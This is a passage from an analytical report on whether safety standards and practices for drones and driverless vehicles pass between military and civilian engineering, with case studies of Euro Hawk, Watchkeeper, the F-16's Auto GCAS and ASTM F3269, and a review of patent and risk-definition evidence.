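NATO found that no code for crewed aircraft would fit drones of up to 150 kg, so it wrote a hybrid code for them, the *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014). The rules are in three columns. The left column contains short, mandatory requirements, such as that the structure must stay intact beyond the limits of normal flight. The middle column gives detailed arguments that would satisfy each requirement, and the right column gives acceptable evidence. A manufacturer that cannot follow a detailed argument may usually offer another that shows a comparable level of safety. This is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

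The code applies in full only to drones that could strike a person with more than 66 joules of energy, a cautious figure that NATO took from studies of blunt injuries. A 1 kg drone has that much energy at about 41 km/h. NATO does not expect a weaker blow to kill, and it lets the certifying authority relax the requirements for drones below the threshold.

The light-drone code draws on both civilian and military sources. NATO lists European civil codes for very light aeroplanes and gliders, an American civilian standard for light sport aeroplanes, *STANAG 4671*, and the British defence ministry's safety standard, *Def Stan 00-56*. The mandatory requirements at the top of the code come from a military list. Civilian rules therefore supplied much of the engineering detail, but the code's structure was largely military.

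### Civilian standards for software and drones

For software, NATO's code for larger drones relies on *DO-178B*, a civil aviation standard published in 1992 by RTCA, an American non-profit organisation. The standard has five levels, from A (the strictest) to E, set by the worst failure the software could contribute to. At each level, the developer must meet a list of objectives and produce evidence for them. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also produce every possible outcome of each decision, and at level A the developer must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

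Software that could cause a catastrophe on an airliner has to meet level A of *DO-178B*, but NATO asks for level B. If two independent parts would both have to fail, it asks for level B for the system as a whole and level C for each part. A military programme can therefore follow *DO-178B* faithfully and do less than an airliner manufacturer would. A developer may also use an equivalent standard if the certifying authority agrees. American civil guidance, which NATO lists among its sources, already allowed lower levels on small aeroplanes, so the military did not invent the relaxation.

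The standard also has a limit that applies equally to civil aircraft. It gives confidence that a program meets its requirements, but much less confidence that the requirements were right.

Civilian drone standards are a more recent addition. ASTM International, an American standards organisation, set up a drone committee in 2003 to help civilian drones fly safely in American airspace. Maxwell (2025), in ASTM's own magazine, reports that the committee did not have military uses in mind, but that its standards on long-distance flight, navigation and detecting other aircraft suit both sectors. According to Phil Kenul, the committee's vice-chair, NATO is considering civil standards where they apply instead of writing its own, and the Pentagon is designing its drone traffic system to work with ASTM's standards.

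Kenul has an interest in the success of these standards, and considering a standard falls short of requiring it. NATO's light-drone code is stronger evidence, because the American standard it lists for light sport aeroplanes also comes from ASTM.

### Euro Hawk

Germany's Euro Hawk shows that airworthiness rules can stop a military programme. It was a version of the American Global Hawk drone, fitted with German sensors for intercepting radio and radar signals. Germany planned to buy five at an estimated cost of about €1.3 billion, according to OSW (2013), a Polish research institute. The defence ministry cancelled the purchase in May 2013, when a test aircraft was already flying. The minister's state secretary said that "the demonstrator could not be certified", according to AINonline's *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order* (2013).

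Federal auditors put spending on the Euro Hawk drone at €668 million, according to DW's *Auditor slams Euro Hawk project* (2013). The defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, told parliament it was €662 million. Pocock reports in *German Defense Minister Says Euro Hawk Termination Partly Due to US* that €360 million of this went on the sensors, which the manufacturer said could also fly on other aircraft. The failure to certify the drone therefore put closer to €300 million at risk.

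The main problem was a lack of evidence. DW reported that the American manufacturer's data appeared insufficient for European certification, and that the tests needed to produce the missing data would have cost hundreds of millions of euros. Documents had pointed to the difficulty since 2004, and the ministry admitted knowing of it since 2011. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a committee of inquiry, which reported on 2 September 2013. In *Euro Hawk*, a summary for one of the governing parties, Spatz wrote that the Americans either could not produce the necessary documents or were not allowed to hand them over. The party had a motive to blame earlier governments and foreign partners, but the point about documents agrees with the other accounts.

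Type certification relies on an applicant who knows the design in detail and can prove it. Germany had bought an aircraft whose design details belonged to a foreign company and were partly a foreign government's secrets. The head of Cassidian, which made the sensors, said in AINonline's *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* (2013) that developers have to take certification standards into account while designing the aircraft, because doing it afterwards is slow and costly.

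Germany responded by strengthening its military regulator. De Maizière promised a military airworthiness authority, and the armed forces' new aviation office took over certification. For the planned successor, the Triton, the manufacturer promised documents that the US government had kept secret for Euro Hawk, according to the Bundestag paper *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne Triton durch die Bundeswehr*. The office's early forecast for the Triton was favourable, but in 2020 Germany gave up that plan too and chose crewed business jets.

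### Watchkeeper

Britain's Watchkeeper did pass its certification. It is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of about 11 metres, which the French company Thales developed for the British Army with the Israeli manufacturer Elbit. A computer flies it, and the crew on the ground control it only indirectly, by sending commands to that computer. The Military Aviation Authority confirmed the airworthiness of the design in September 2013. Five Watchkeepers then crashed in less than four years:

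| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2014 | West Wales Airport | The computer concluded that the drone had landed while it was still on approach |
| 2 November 2015 | Boscombe Down | The drone crashed while trying to land in bad weather |
| 3 February 2017 | West Wales Airport | Ice in the airspeed probe confused the flight controls, and the drone stalled |
| 24 March 2017 | Cardigan Bay | The main computer channel failed while the backup was on standby |
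| 13 June 2018 | West Wales Airport | The drone crashed while trying to land |

In the 2014 crash, the computer pitched the drone into the ground even though the landing logic had functioned, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. This looks like a case where the program ran as written but the design was wrong, which a software standard is poor at catching. After the report on the 2015 crash, the head of the Defence Safety Authority judged that the army should no longer consider the drone an "all-weather" aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*.

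The fullest account concerns the crash of 24 March 2017. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), the flight computer had two channels, A and B. B was supposed to follow everything A did and take over if A failed, but on this flight it never received the command to leave standby because neither of its data links was working. A monitor could detect that B was switched on but not which mode it was in. When A failed, probably because of a faulty fuse or capacitor, the monitor handed control to B, which could not fly the aircraft.

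The Minuteman analysts had shown how an unrepaired fault makes a dangerous coincidence more likely. On Watchkeeper, the pre-flight tests showed the fault. When codes 644 and 649 appeared together, they meant that B would stay on standby for the whole flight. The aircraft that crashed had made at least 11 flights with both codes showing in the previous six weeks, and the operators thought the combination was acceptable. A maintenance procedure for the codes had existed since August 2013, but staff at Thales and at its maintenance company were surprised when the investigators found it.

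The rule broken in this case had a civilian origin. Britain had replaced its older scheme for approving military maintenance companies with one based on *EMAR 145*, which is itself based on EASA's civil rules. The new scheme required the company to follow the official maintenance procedures. The investigators called the failure to follow them the most significant breach of regulation they found, and concluded that it had made the accident more likely.

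The design had a separate weakness, which the investigators did not trace to a civilian rule. The defence ministry's safety assessment focused on the integrity of individual units, especially their software, and paid too little attention to how the units interacted. The flight computer's software had the second-highest of four integrity levels under *Def Stan 00-56*, a military standard, but that rating could not show that the monitor lacked information it needed. Watchkeeper was therefore not simply a failure of borrowed civil rules.

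Lieutenant General Richard Felton, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both the ministry and Thales, the company responsible for the drone's design, for not fully understanding how it worked. Its flight reference cards, which set out the crew's checks and drills for normal and emergency operation, ran to 265 pages, compared with 80 for the army's Wildcat helicopter. The British regulator had nevertheless approved the design, whereas German certifiers had refused to approve an aircraft whose design data they could not get.

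## The view that practices move both ways: collision avoidance and driverless vehicles

Writers who think safety practices move in both directions cite aircraft collision avoidance and driverless vehicles as examples. In both cases, defence agencies paid for much of the early technology, and civilian organisations later wrote general standards for assuring its safety. There is good evidence that ideas and people moved from defence to the civilian sector, but much less that defence organisations have adopted the resulting civilian standards.

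### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover. At the instructor's third call, a computer on the F-16 rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

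*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this incident to introduce the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Development began in 1984, according to *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes* (Cragg, 2009). The US Air Force's research laboratory and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA, so even this military system had a civilian partner.

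Pilots who fly undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Airliners have carried ground-proximity warnings since the 1970s, but a warning is no use to an unconscious pilot. Auto GCAS takes over the controls:

1. The computer finds the aircraft's position, partly from GPS, and reads the height of the surrounding ground from a digital map.
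2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. On the F-16 the recovery is always the same: roll the wings level, then pull up at five times the force of gravity.
3. It compares this path with the terrain, plus a safety margin. As long as the path stays clear, the pilot keeps control, even in a steep dive.
4. When the path first touches the margin, the computer flies the recovery.
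5. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

The recovery therefore starts "at the last instant", in the words of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a computer that kept interrupting them. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an alert pilot would not object to a recovery that began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. At 400 knots an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

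The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The computer must not start a recovery during in-flight refuelling or landing, or when equipment it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection.

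The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports in *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents since it entered service. Counting an incident as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is fairly safe to conclude when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. But the total does not show how many crashes the system failed to prevent. In the tests that Cragg reported in 2009, the system was 98 percent effective. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*).

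### The general design and its limits

Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance. A complex controller, which may be a pilot, an autopilot or a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks for approaching danger, and if it detects any, a switch passes control to a simple backup, such as the fixed pull-up manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues explain the central calculation with a car heading for a wall. The car may be in danger long before it hits anything, because it may already be going too fast to stop. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest braking available, the car can stop in time only if

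v² ≤ 2ad

If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so the monitor has to apply the brakes before the wall is closer than that. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the limit should be at least 27 metres. It would have to be longer on a wet road.

An F-16's motion is too complicated for such a short formula, so Auto GCAS simulates the recovery repeatedly during flight. In both cases, engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, but they can leave the complex controller largely unproven and update it without repeating the whole proof. This makes the method attractive for software that learns, because nobody can yet verify a large neural network the way aviation authorities expect.

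Run-time assurance works only if engineers can express the danger as a limit and know a manoeuvre that reliably keeps the machine within it. They can do this for flying into the ground, but not for attacking the wrong building, because the monitor would have to identify the right building. That may be as hard as the problem the complex controller was designed to solve.

The monitor can also fail. If its map or position is wrong, it may act too late or when there is no danger. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the extra equipment adds cost, parts that can break and openings for a cyberattack, and advise against it where a simple controller would do the job. They also say that the monitor should not remove the need for some confidence in the complex controller itself.

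### From the F-16 to a civilian drone standard

The civilian standard for run-time assurance is ASTM *F3269*. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), guides drone makers in producing evidence for civil aviation authorities. There are two accounts of where the standard came from.

In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog trace the standard directly to the F-16. Skoog, a NASA engineer, had worked for decades on Auto GCAS, the fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system. After research on the fighter version ended in 2011, the team restructured the software to suit other kinds of aircraft and began working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on light aircraft and small drones. It then built a drone system with several monitors, including ones for ground collisions, airspace boundaries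 and forced landings. Because two monitors could demand different manoeuvres, the team added rules for choosing between them, such as putting human life before the aircraft. According to Hook and Skoog, the FAA learned of this work and saw it as a way to certify autonomy, and ASTM then set up a working group to write the idea into a standard.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), who were revising the standard and one of whom chaired the working group, trace a longer history in *ASTM F3269*. They begin in 1998, when control engineers proposed the "simplex architecture", which pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, more trustworthy one. One early advocate had industrial uses such as semiconductor manufacturing in mind as well as aircraft. A 2013 Air Force Research Laboratory study then applied the name "run time assurance", and in 2016 Hook and others examined the method for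 civilian autopilots. Nagarajan and colleagues credit the NASA drone system mainly with shaping the rules for multiple monitors in the standard's second edition.

The second account is more convincing about the basic idea, which was in print long before the drone work. Hook and Skoog also had reason to stress their own part. But defence research has a large role in both accounts, and the working group used Auto GCAS as an example in an appendix to the second edition. Researchers from the Air Force laboratory, including Hobbs, contributed to the revision. Auto GCAS was therefore an important source for the civilian standard, though not the only one.

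The civilian drafters changed the purpose of the method. Auto GCAS protects a trained pilot, who can turn it off, whereas *F3269* is meant to protect other people from software that nobody has been able to certify. The drafters therefore added stricter general rules. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex software would have needed. Every condition in which the software may operate must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must supply it or forbid operation in that condition.

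Nagarajan and colleagues write that a monitor should take into account whether the backup is available and sound. The committee discussed this but left it out of the requirements in the 2021 draft because it seemed to prescribe too much of the design. The omission is striking because the Watchkeeper drone that crashed off Wales in 2017 did so after its monitor switched control to a backup channel that could not fly the aircraft.

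The final second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer has the word "unmanned" in its title. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving complex software safe during design. Military researchers have meanwhile continued their own work on run-time assurance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a test aircraft. These functions adjust the pilot's or autopilot's commands gradually as a limit approaches, instead of switching abruptly to a backup. The paper is not evidence that the Air Force has adopted the civilian standard.

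### The DARPA races and the engineers who left

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held three public races to speed up the development of driverless vehicles, after Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. In the first race, in March 2004, no vehicle finished the course of about 140 miles in the Mojave Desert, and the best covered just over 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won. In November 2007 the vehicles drove among other traffic through the streets of a closed air base in California, and Carnegie Mellon University's entry won.

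DARPA kept the public safe at its driverless vehicle competitions mainly by closing the courses and requiring a radio-controlled emergency stop on every vehicle. In 2007 the vehicles also had to obey California's traffic laws, so a defence agency was already judging driverless vehicles by civilian rules.

Google started its driverless car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team. These engineers brought experience with sensors, mapping and software to a commercial company. They probably brought less safety practice, because a race on a closed course, with someone ready to press a stop button, did not require evidence that a vehicle could drive safely among the public for years.

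### Standards for cars without drivers

Civilian engineers had to develop that kind of evidence, and their existing standard for electronic systems in cars, *ISO 26262* (2011), was written for cars with a driver. Engineers using it rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together these ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest.

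A fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation gets level B if at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the accident, and level D, the strictest, if fewer than 90 percent could. Removing the driver therefore tends to push faults in steering and braking towards level D.

*ISO 26262* also deals with equipment that malfunctions. A working camera may still fail to make out a white lorry against a bright sky. *ISO 21448*, published in full in 2022, covers this kind of hazard, along with foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. They try to reduce both the known hazards and the chance of meeting an unknown one. The first version, from 2019, mainly concerned systems that assist a driver, so the absence of a driver was only part of the reason for the standard.

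*UL 4600*, a 2020 American standard, directly addresses vehicles without a human driver. It requires the developer to produce a safety case but does not set a particular test or pass mark.

These standards do not yet solve the problem of software that learns. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, conclude that current methods cannot deal with some basic difficulties. One difficulty is that developers often train a general model further for a specific task, which changes its behaviour, so any earlier proof of safety no longer applies. Ullrich and colleagues recommend checking throughout the vehicle's life whether the data it encounters still resemble the training data.

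### Civilian vehicle standards on the battlefield

The evidence that armies require these standards for uncrewed ground vehicles is weak, because it shows interest but nothing that obliges a supplier to comply. Most of it is proposals and research, such as the 2025 paper that suggested using *ISO 26262* to help contractors meet the military safety standard. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) sorted recent methods by where they would fit in developing, buying and maintaining such systems. The paper was meant to help defence buyers plan tests and explain risks, and Wigness works for the US Army Research Laboratory. *Autonomous Systems*, a volume Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, included a chapter on the legal and policy problems of driverless cars, and a Danish general advised military planners in the preface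 to take note of them.

Some military conditions are easier than civilian ones. In *Automotive and defence can learn from each other*, Monkhouse, a safety engineer at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, points out that people who work with military vehicles usually have extensive training, while anyone may step into a robotaxi. Monkhouse adds that military vehicles typically drive in simpler surroundings than a busy city.

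An enemy, however, undermines several assumptions behind the civilian standards. Under *ISO 26262*, engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise. In war, an opponent who finds a pattern that confuses a vehicle's sensors can produce it every day, so a rare hazard may become common. Hall (2017), then an analyst for the US Joint Staff, warns in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will behave against an adversary that adapts. Hall also notes that machines lack the common sense people use to recognise false data.

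Another difficulty is that run-time assurance needs a safe backup, which may not exist in combat. A driverless car in trouble can often pull over, and Ellis and colleagues note that an unnecessary stop is likely to do less harm than hitting a pedestrian. On a battlefield, an enemy may destroy or capture a vehicle that stops.

Testing has a similar problem. A good score on test data is reassuring only if later conditions resemble those of the tests, and Ellis and colleagues consider this especially doubtful in contested environments. During a war, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever data look unfamiliar might raise one much of the time.

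These objections apply mainly to combat. An army lorry driving itself between two bases in peacetime uses the same roads as civilian lorries and endangers the same people, so civilian standards should fit it fairly well.

### The Pentagon's guide for uncrewed systems

The Pentagon wrote its own safety guidance, with civilian help, before any of these vehicle standards existed. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) had contributors from the armed services, NASA, the civilian standards institute NIST, private industry and universities. Its 30 "precepts" set general aims and leave the solution to the designer. For instance, crews should treat an uncrewed system as unsafe until they have verified that it is safe, and should load or power its weapons as late as possible. A separate study compared the precepts with more than 115 defence policies,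 standards and similar documents, and found that 12 of the 30 did not appear in existing policy at all.

The list of participants does not show who contributed which idea, but the guide explicitly refers defence managers to a civilian source for advice on safety culture, a checklist from Britain's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations. The guide's examples of poor safety culture are also civilian: the Chernobyl accident, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the design of the Ford Pinto.

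The framework, however, is military. The guide tells programme managers to use it with *MIL-STD-882*, the Pentagon's system safety standard. Many of the hazards it covers, including enemy jamming, battle damage, capture and firing on friendly troops, would not belong in a standard for family cars. It is also only guidance, and it explains that its use of "shall" reflects how concerned safety specialists were.

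By 2018 a Pentagon team was updating the guide. In *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, a presentation for the team, Alex (2018) listed AI among the critical gaps and reported that there was no substantive safety guidance or policy for it. The team proposed that newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone had validated it. It also proposed that, when no human was supervising, simple and predictable software should check the autonomous functions as they ran.

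The second proposal closely resembles run-time assurance and came a year after ASTM's first edition. Without a citation, the resemblance is poor evidence that the Pentagon borrowed the idea back, because Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers in many fields have invented run-time assurance independently, under names such as "safety filtering" and "emergency braking".

### Whether "both ways" can be tested

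The view that practices move both ways describes this history fairly, but it doesn't explain why a particular practice moved when it did. It is also easy to support, because one example in each direction over sixty years would make it true, and anyone who looks for such examples will probably find some.

A fairer test would start with a sample chosen in advance, such as every safety standard for uncrewed vehicles that military and civilian bodies issued over a given period. Researchers could count how many standards from each sector cite a source from the other. If nearly all the citations went in one direction, the claim would be false for that period. Researchers would have to define "nearly all" before counting, and treat joint projects such as Auto GCAS separately, since these did not originate in a single sector.

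A more interesting claim is that each sector improves what it borrows and passes it back. Supporting this would require evidence that one sector changed a practice and the other later adopted the change. Fault tree analysis comes close, since Boeing's engineers adapted it for aircraft before it reached NATO's drone code. For run-time assurance, the evidence would be a military contract or standard that cites *F3269* or repeats its rule that every operating condition needs both a monitor and a backup. For driverless vehicles, it would be an army contract that requires *UL 4600*.

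We could also use the claim to predict when practices will move. Auto GCAS had to satisfy the Air Force and its pilots, but drone makers and car companies must convince regulators and the public. General Atomics faced a similar demand with Protector, and met it with a code derived from civil rules. If the need to convince outsiders brings civilian standards into defence, armies should adopt them first for vehicles that use public roads in peacetime, and last for vehicles that fight. If armies required them for combat vehicles first, or ignored them even for vehicles on public roads, this explanation would be wrong.

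## The view that little crosses at all

Sceptics argue that military and civilian engineers work so separately that safety practices mostly stay where they began. It would be wrong to say that none cross, because fault tree analysis passed from missiles to airliners and European defence ministries copied civil airworthiness rules. But those cases could be exceptions, and safety practices for AI might cross less easily than aviation rules did. The sceptics' arguments about risk and law are stronger than their best figures, which come from patents and support their view less than they seem to.

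### European patents

Schmid and colleagues started with 5,365 patents from EU countries, dated between the start of 2008 and 1 June 2018. They used the classes that patent offices assign to separate civilian AI from defence. One class, for computer systems built on special models such as neural networks, represented civilian AI, and two classes for weapons and ammunition represented defence. Only 724 of the patents cited others. Of the 2,438 citations, 1,890 came from weapons patents, 524 came from AI patents, and 24 had an unknown origin. No citation linked the AI class with the weapons classes.

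The choice of classes makes this result less surprising. Only 14.6 percent of the AI patents cited another patent in the AI class, although this was the largest single group, so the class misses most of AI's own connections. An inventor who puts a neural network into a missile's seeker might cite a patent on image recognition, which patent offices file elsewhere, and the study would not count that as a link to AI.

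Schmid and colleagues then took the German patents and sorted the companies instead. They counted a company as part of the defence industry if it was among the world's 100 largest arms sellers or if arms made up more than half of its sales. Where they had no sales figures, they judged by its products. A chart in the paper shows 804 citations:

| Citing company | Cited company | AI patents | Weapons patents |
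|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Civilian | 93 | 72 |
| Defence | Civilian | 12 | 0 |
| Civilian | Defence | 3 | 101 |
| Defence | Defence | 1 | 522 |

The paper describes this as almost no diffusion between the sectors, but its figures show that 116 of the 804 citations crossed, or about one in seven. In most of these, a civilian company cited a defence company's weapons patent. In AI, defence companies cited civilian ones 12 times and civilian companies cited defence ones three times, but the paper's text mentions only the three.

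Twelve citations are too few to show a trend, and some may have no military purpose. Airbus counts as a defence company here because of its large arms sales, although it mainly makes civilian aircraft. The arms maker Rheinmetall also skews the defence total, because it cited its own patents 231 times.

Even a complete and current patent record would leave out safety practices, and patents also miss a great deal of AI. European law does not allow patents on mathematical methods as such, so a program needs a "technical character" to qualify. Companies may also rent machine learning as a service and have nothing to patent. Inventors file many more AI patents in Japan, the United States and China than in Europe. The data stop more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

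### Thirteen documents from one institute

To look at values as well as inventions, Schmid and colleagues read 13 documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute that works on imaging and automation for civilian customers and the armed forces. Seven documents were military and six civilian, ranging from web pages and a product flyer to scientific papers. The researchers compared them with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

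The military documents put relatively more weight on accuracy, robustness and the quality of information. One paper on 3D building reconstruction reported reasonably accurate height measurements but less precise detection of buildings. The civilian documents put more weight on explainability, which is whether a person can understand how the system reached its result. A paper on recognising group behaviour described explainability as essential.

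If the contrast is real, the two sectors want different kinds of assurance even when the same institute does the work, but the evidence for it is thin. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative, and some of their classifications are doubtful. They treat a driving paper's praise for the "expressiveness" of a mathematical method as a sign of explainability, but in that field the word normally refers to the range of paths a method can represent, which has little to do with how understandable it is. They also illustrate military priorities with two documents that they list as civilian.

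### Why civilian autonomy is hard to bring into defence

Maaike Verbruggen's *The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that armed forces would struggle to obtain and use civilian AI. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University site, summarises the reasons. Many companies find that governments spend too little to make their buying procedures worth the trouble. The military and civilian sectors also do business differently and have few social ties.

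Employees may refuse to take part even when their managers agree. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which began as a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

Verbruggen's other main point is that engineers cannot take a finished civilian program, rename a few variables and "add a machine gun to it". They need training data from war, which are hard to collect and label, and fighting is too unpredictable for past data to be a reliable guide. The barriers differ between countries. In Israel, where military service is compulsory, about 90 percent of technology workers are veterans and already understand what the armed forces need. In China, the line between public and private is less distinct.

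Later contracts have made part of this argument out of date. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the following month the US Army signed an agreement with the data company Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The final spending may be much lower, but buying procedures clearly no longer keep the largest AI companies away. Project Maven also continued after Google left, and it relies indirectly on Nvidia's commercial chips, according to *Security and competitiveness* (2025), a paper from the EU's security research institute, EUISS. *The Militarization of Technology* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) describes a growing range of companies and research institutes directly or indirectly involved in military production.

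Resistance has weakened but not disappeared. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A year later, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over which military uses the company's terms could forbid.

The contracts are weaker evidence about adaptation. Verbruggen was writing about autonomous weapons, and armed forces can use a language model to summarise reports without much of the extra work that a weapon would need. Adapting civilian practices is still difficult for software that controls vehicles and weapons. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) proposes bringing civilian methods of designing, testing and updating software into defence. It reports that these methods have been proven in fields such as car-making and energy but still have to be tested against jamming and deliberate attack. Full trials under realistic military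 conditions are not planned until 2029–30. The researchers work for fortiss, a Munich institute that hopes to take part, so they have a reason to stress how much work remains, though no obvious reason to understate how much has already crossed.

### Separation as European policy

Some of the separation in Europe was deliberate. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, funds only work that focuses exclusively on civil applications, according to a 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Military research has its own fund. Most German universities have adopted "civil clauses", which commit them to research for peaceful purposes. In the United States, military agencies have long paid for research intended for both military and civilian use. The patent study therefore covered a region where one would expect fewer links than in the United States.

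European governments are now removing some of these barriers. An EU regulation of December 2025 opened one of the civilian funds to military and dual-use start-ups, and the European Commission has proposed that the next Horizon programme, for 2028 to 2034, also support dual-use work. In March 2026 a court in Bavaria found that the state could prohibit civil clauses but could not force universities to work with the armed forces.

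These changes offer a way to test the sceptics' explanation. If separate funding and careers kept safety methods apart, European military projects should cite civilian methods more often as the funds merge. If they don't, something else is probably keeping the methods apart.

### What each sector means by acceptable risk

Engineers in both sectors start from almost the same definition of risk. The EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, in the text that a law firm reproduces as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*. The US Department of Defense uses the same combination in *MIL-STD-882E* but applies it to a "mishap", and a mishap has to be unintentional. A missile that kills the people it was aimed at has not caused one. (The standard does make an exception for the environment, where damage from planned events also counts.)

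The sectors also differ over who decides how much risk is acceptable. In the civilian car standard *ISO 26262*, a risk is unreasonable if it would be unacceptable under society's moral concepts. In *MIL-STD-882E*, an acceptable risk is one the designated official is willing to accept without further measures. The Pentagon's stated aim is acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that an official may accept a known danger because troops urgently need the equipment.

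Defence ministries don't all follow the same principle. The British standard *Def Stan 00-56* requires developers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Koopman and Widen point out that this rule can be stricter than the car standard, because developers must reduce even an acceptable risk further if it is practicable. It can also be laxer, since a new technology may have dangers that nobody can yet practicably reduce.

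Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, use an air-defence battery that protects a populated area to show why civilian safety standards are difficult to apply to weapons. The battery can cause unintended harm, for example if debris falls on a house or a missile launches by accident. It is also designed to harm the attacker. Read strictly, civilian standards would require its designers to reduce both kinds of harm, which would defeat its purpose. Braun and colleagues propose leaving the intended harm to military decisions and the law of war. Designers would reduce the unintended harm as civilian engineers do, and planners would compare what remains with the harm an attack would do without the battery.

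That comparison can change the decision, as some invented figures show. Suppose a city has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that would kill 50 people, an average of 0.5 deaths a year. A battery that stops half of all attacks reduces this to 0.25, and accidents in storage and maintenance add 0.01, for a total of 0.26. An engineer who counted only the harm the battery causes would see risk rise from zero to 0.01, and might reject a system that nearly halves the expected deaths.

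If the chance of an attack is really 1 in 10,000, the average is 0.005 deaths a year without the battery and 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125 with it. The battery now makes the city more dangerous, though its design has not changed. Braun and colleagues admit that such threats are extremely hard to calculate, and that a battery may itself become a target or affect escalation. A system may also take decades to develop, and the threat may be quite different by then.

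An engineer could use the same fault tree to estimate the 0.01 probability in either sector. The risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act, does not transfer easily, because a civilian threshold normally leaves out what an enemy would do if the system did not exist. Braun and colleagues conclude that civilian approaches are only partly applicable to defence. Their paper is a conceptual proposal by engineers with a background in cars, and they have not tried it on a real programme.

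Civilian engineers also have to ask what happens when a machine avoids an accident by failing to do something useful. Robotaxis in San Francisco have stopped in the road when they could not handle a situation safely, which lowers their own risk of crashing but can block a fire engine. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen. Nobody has definitively shown that these injured anyone, but delays to emergency crews put people at risk. The similarity to the military question may make the two approaches easier to combine than their definitions suggest.

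### Where civilian law stops

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, applies only to civil aircraft. It treats any aircraft used in military, customs or police services as a state aircraft. Classification depends on use, so a transport aircraft can be civil when an airline flies it and a state aircraft when an air force does. When governments write rules for their state aircraft, they promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

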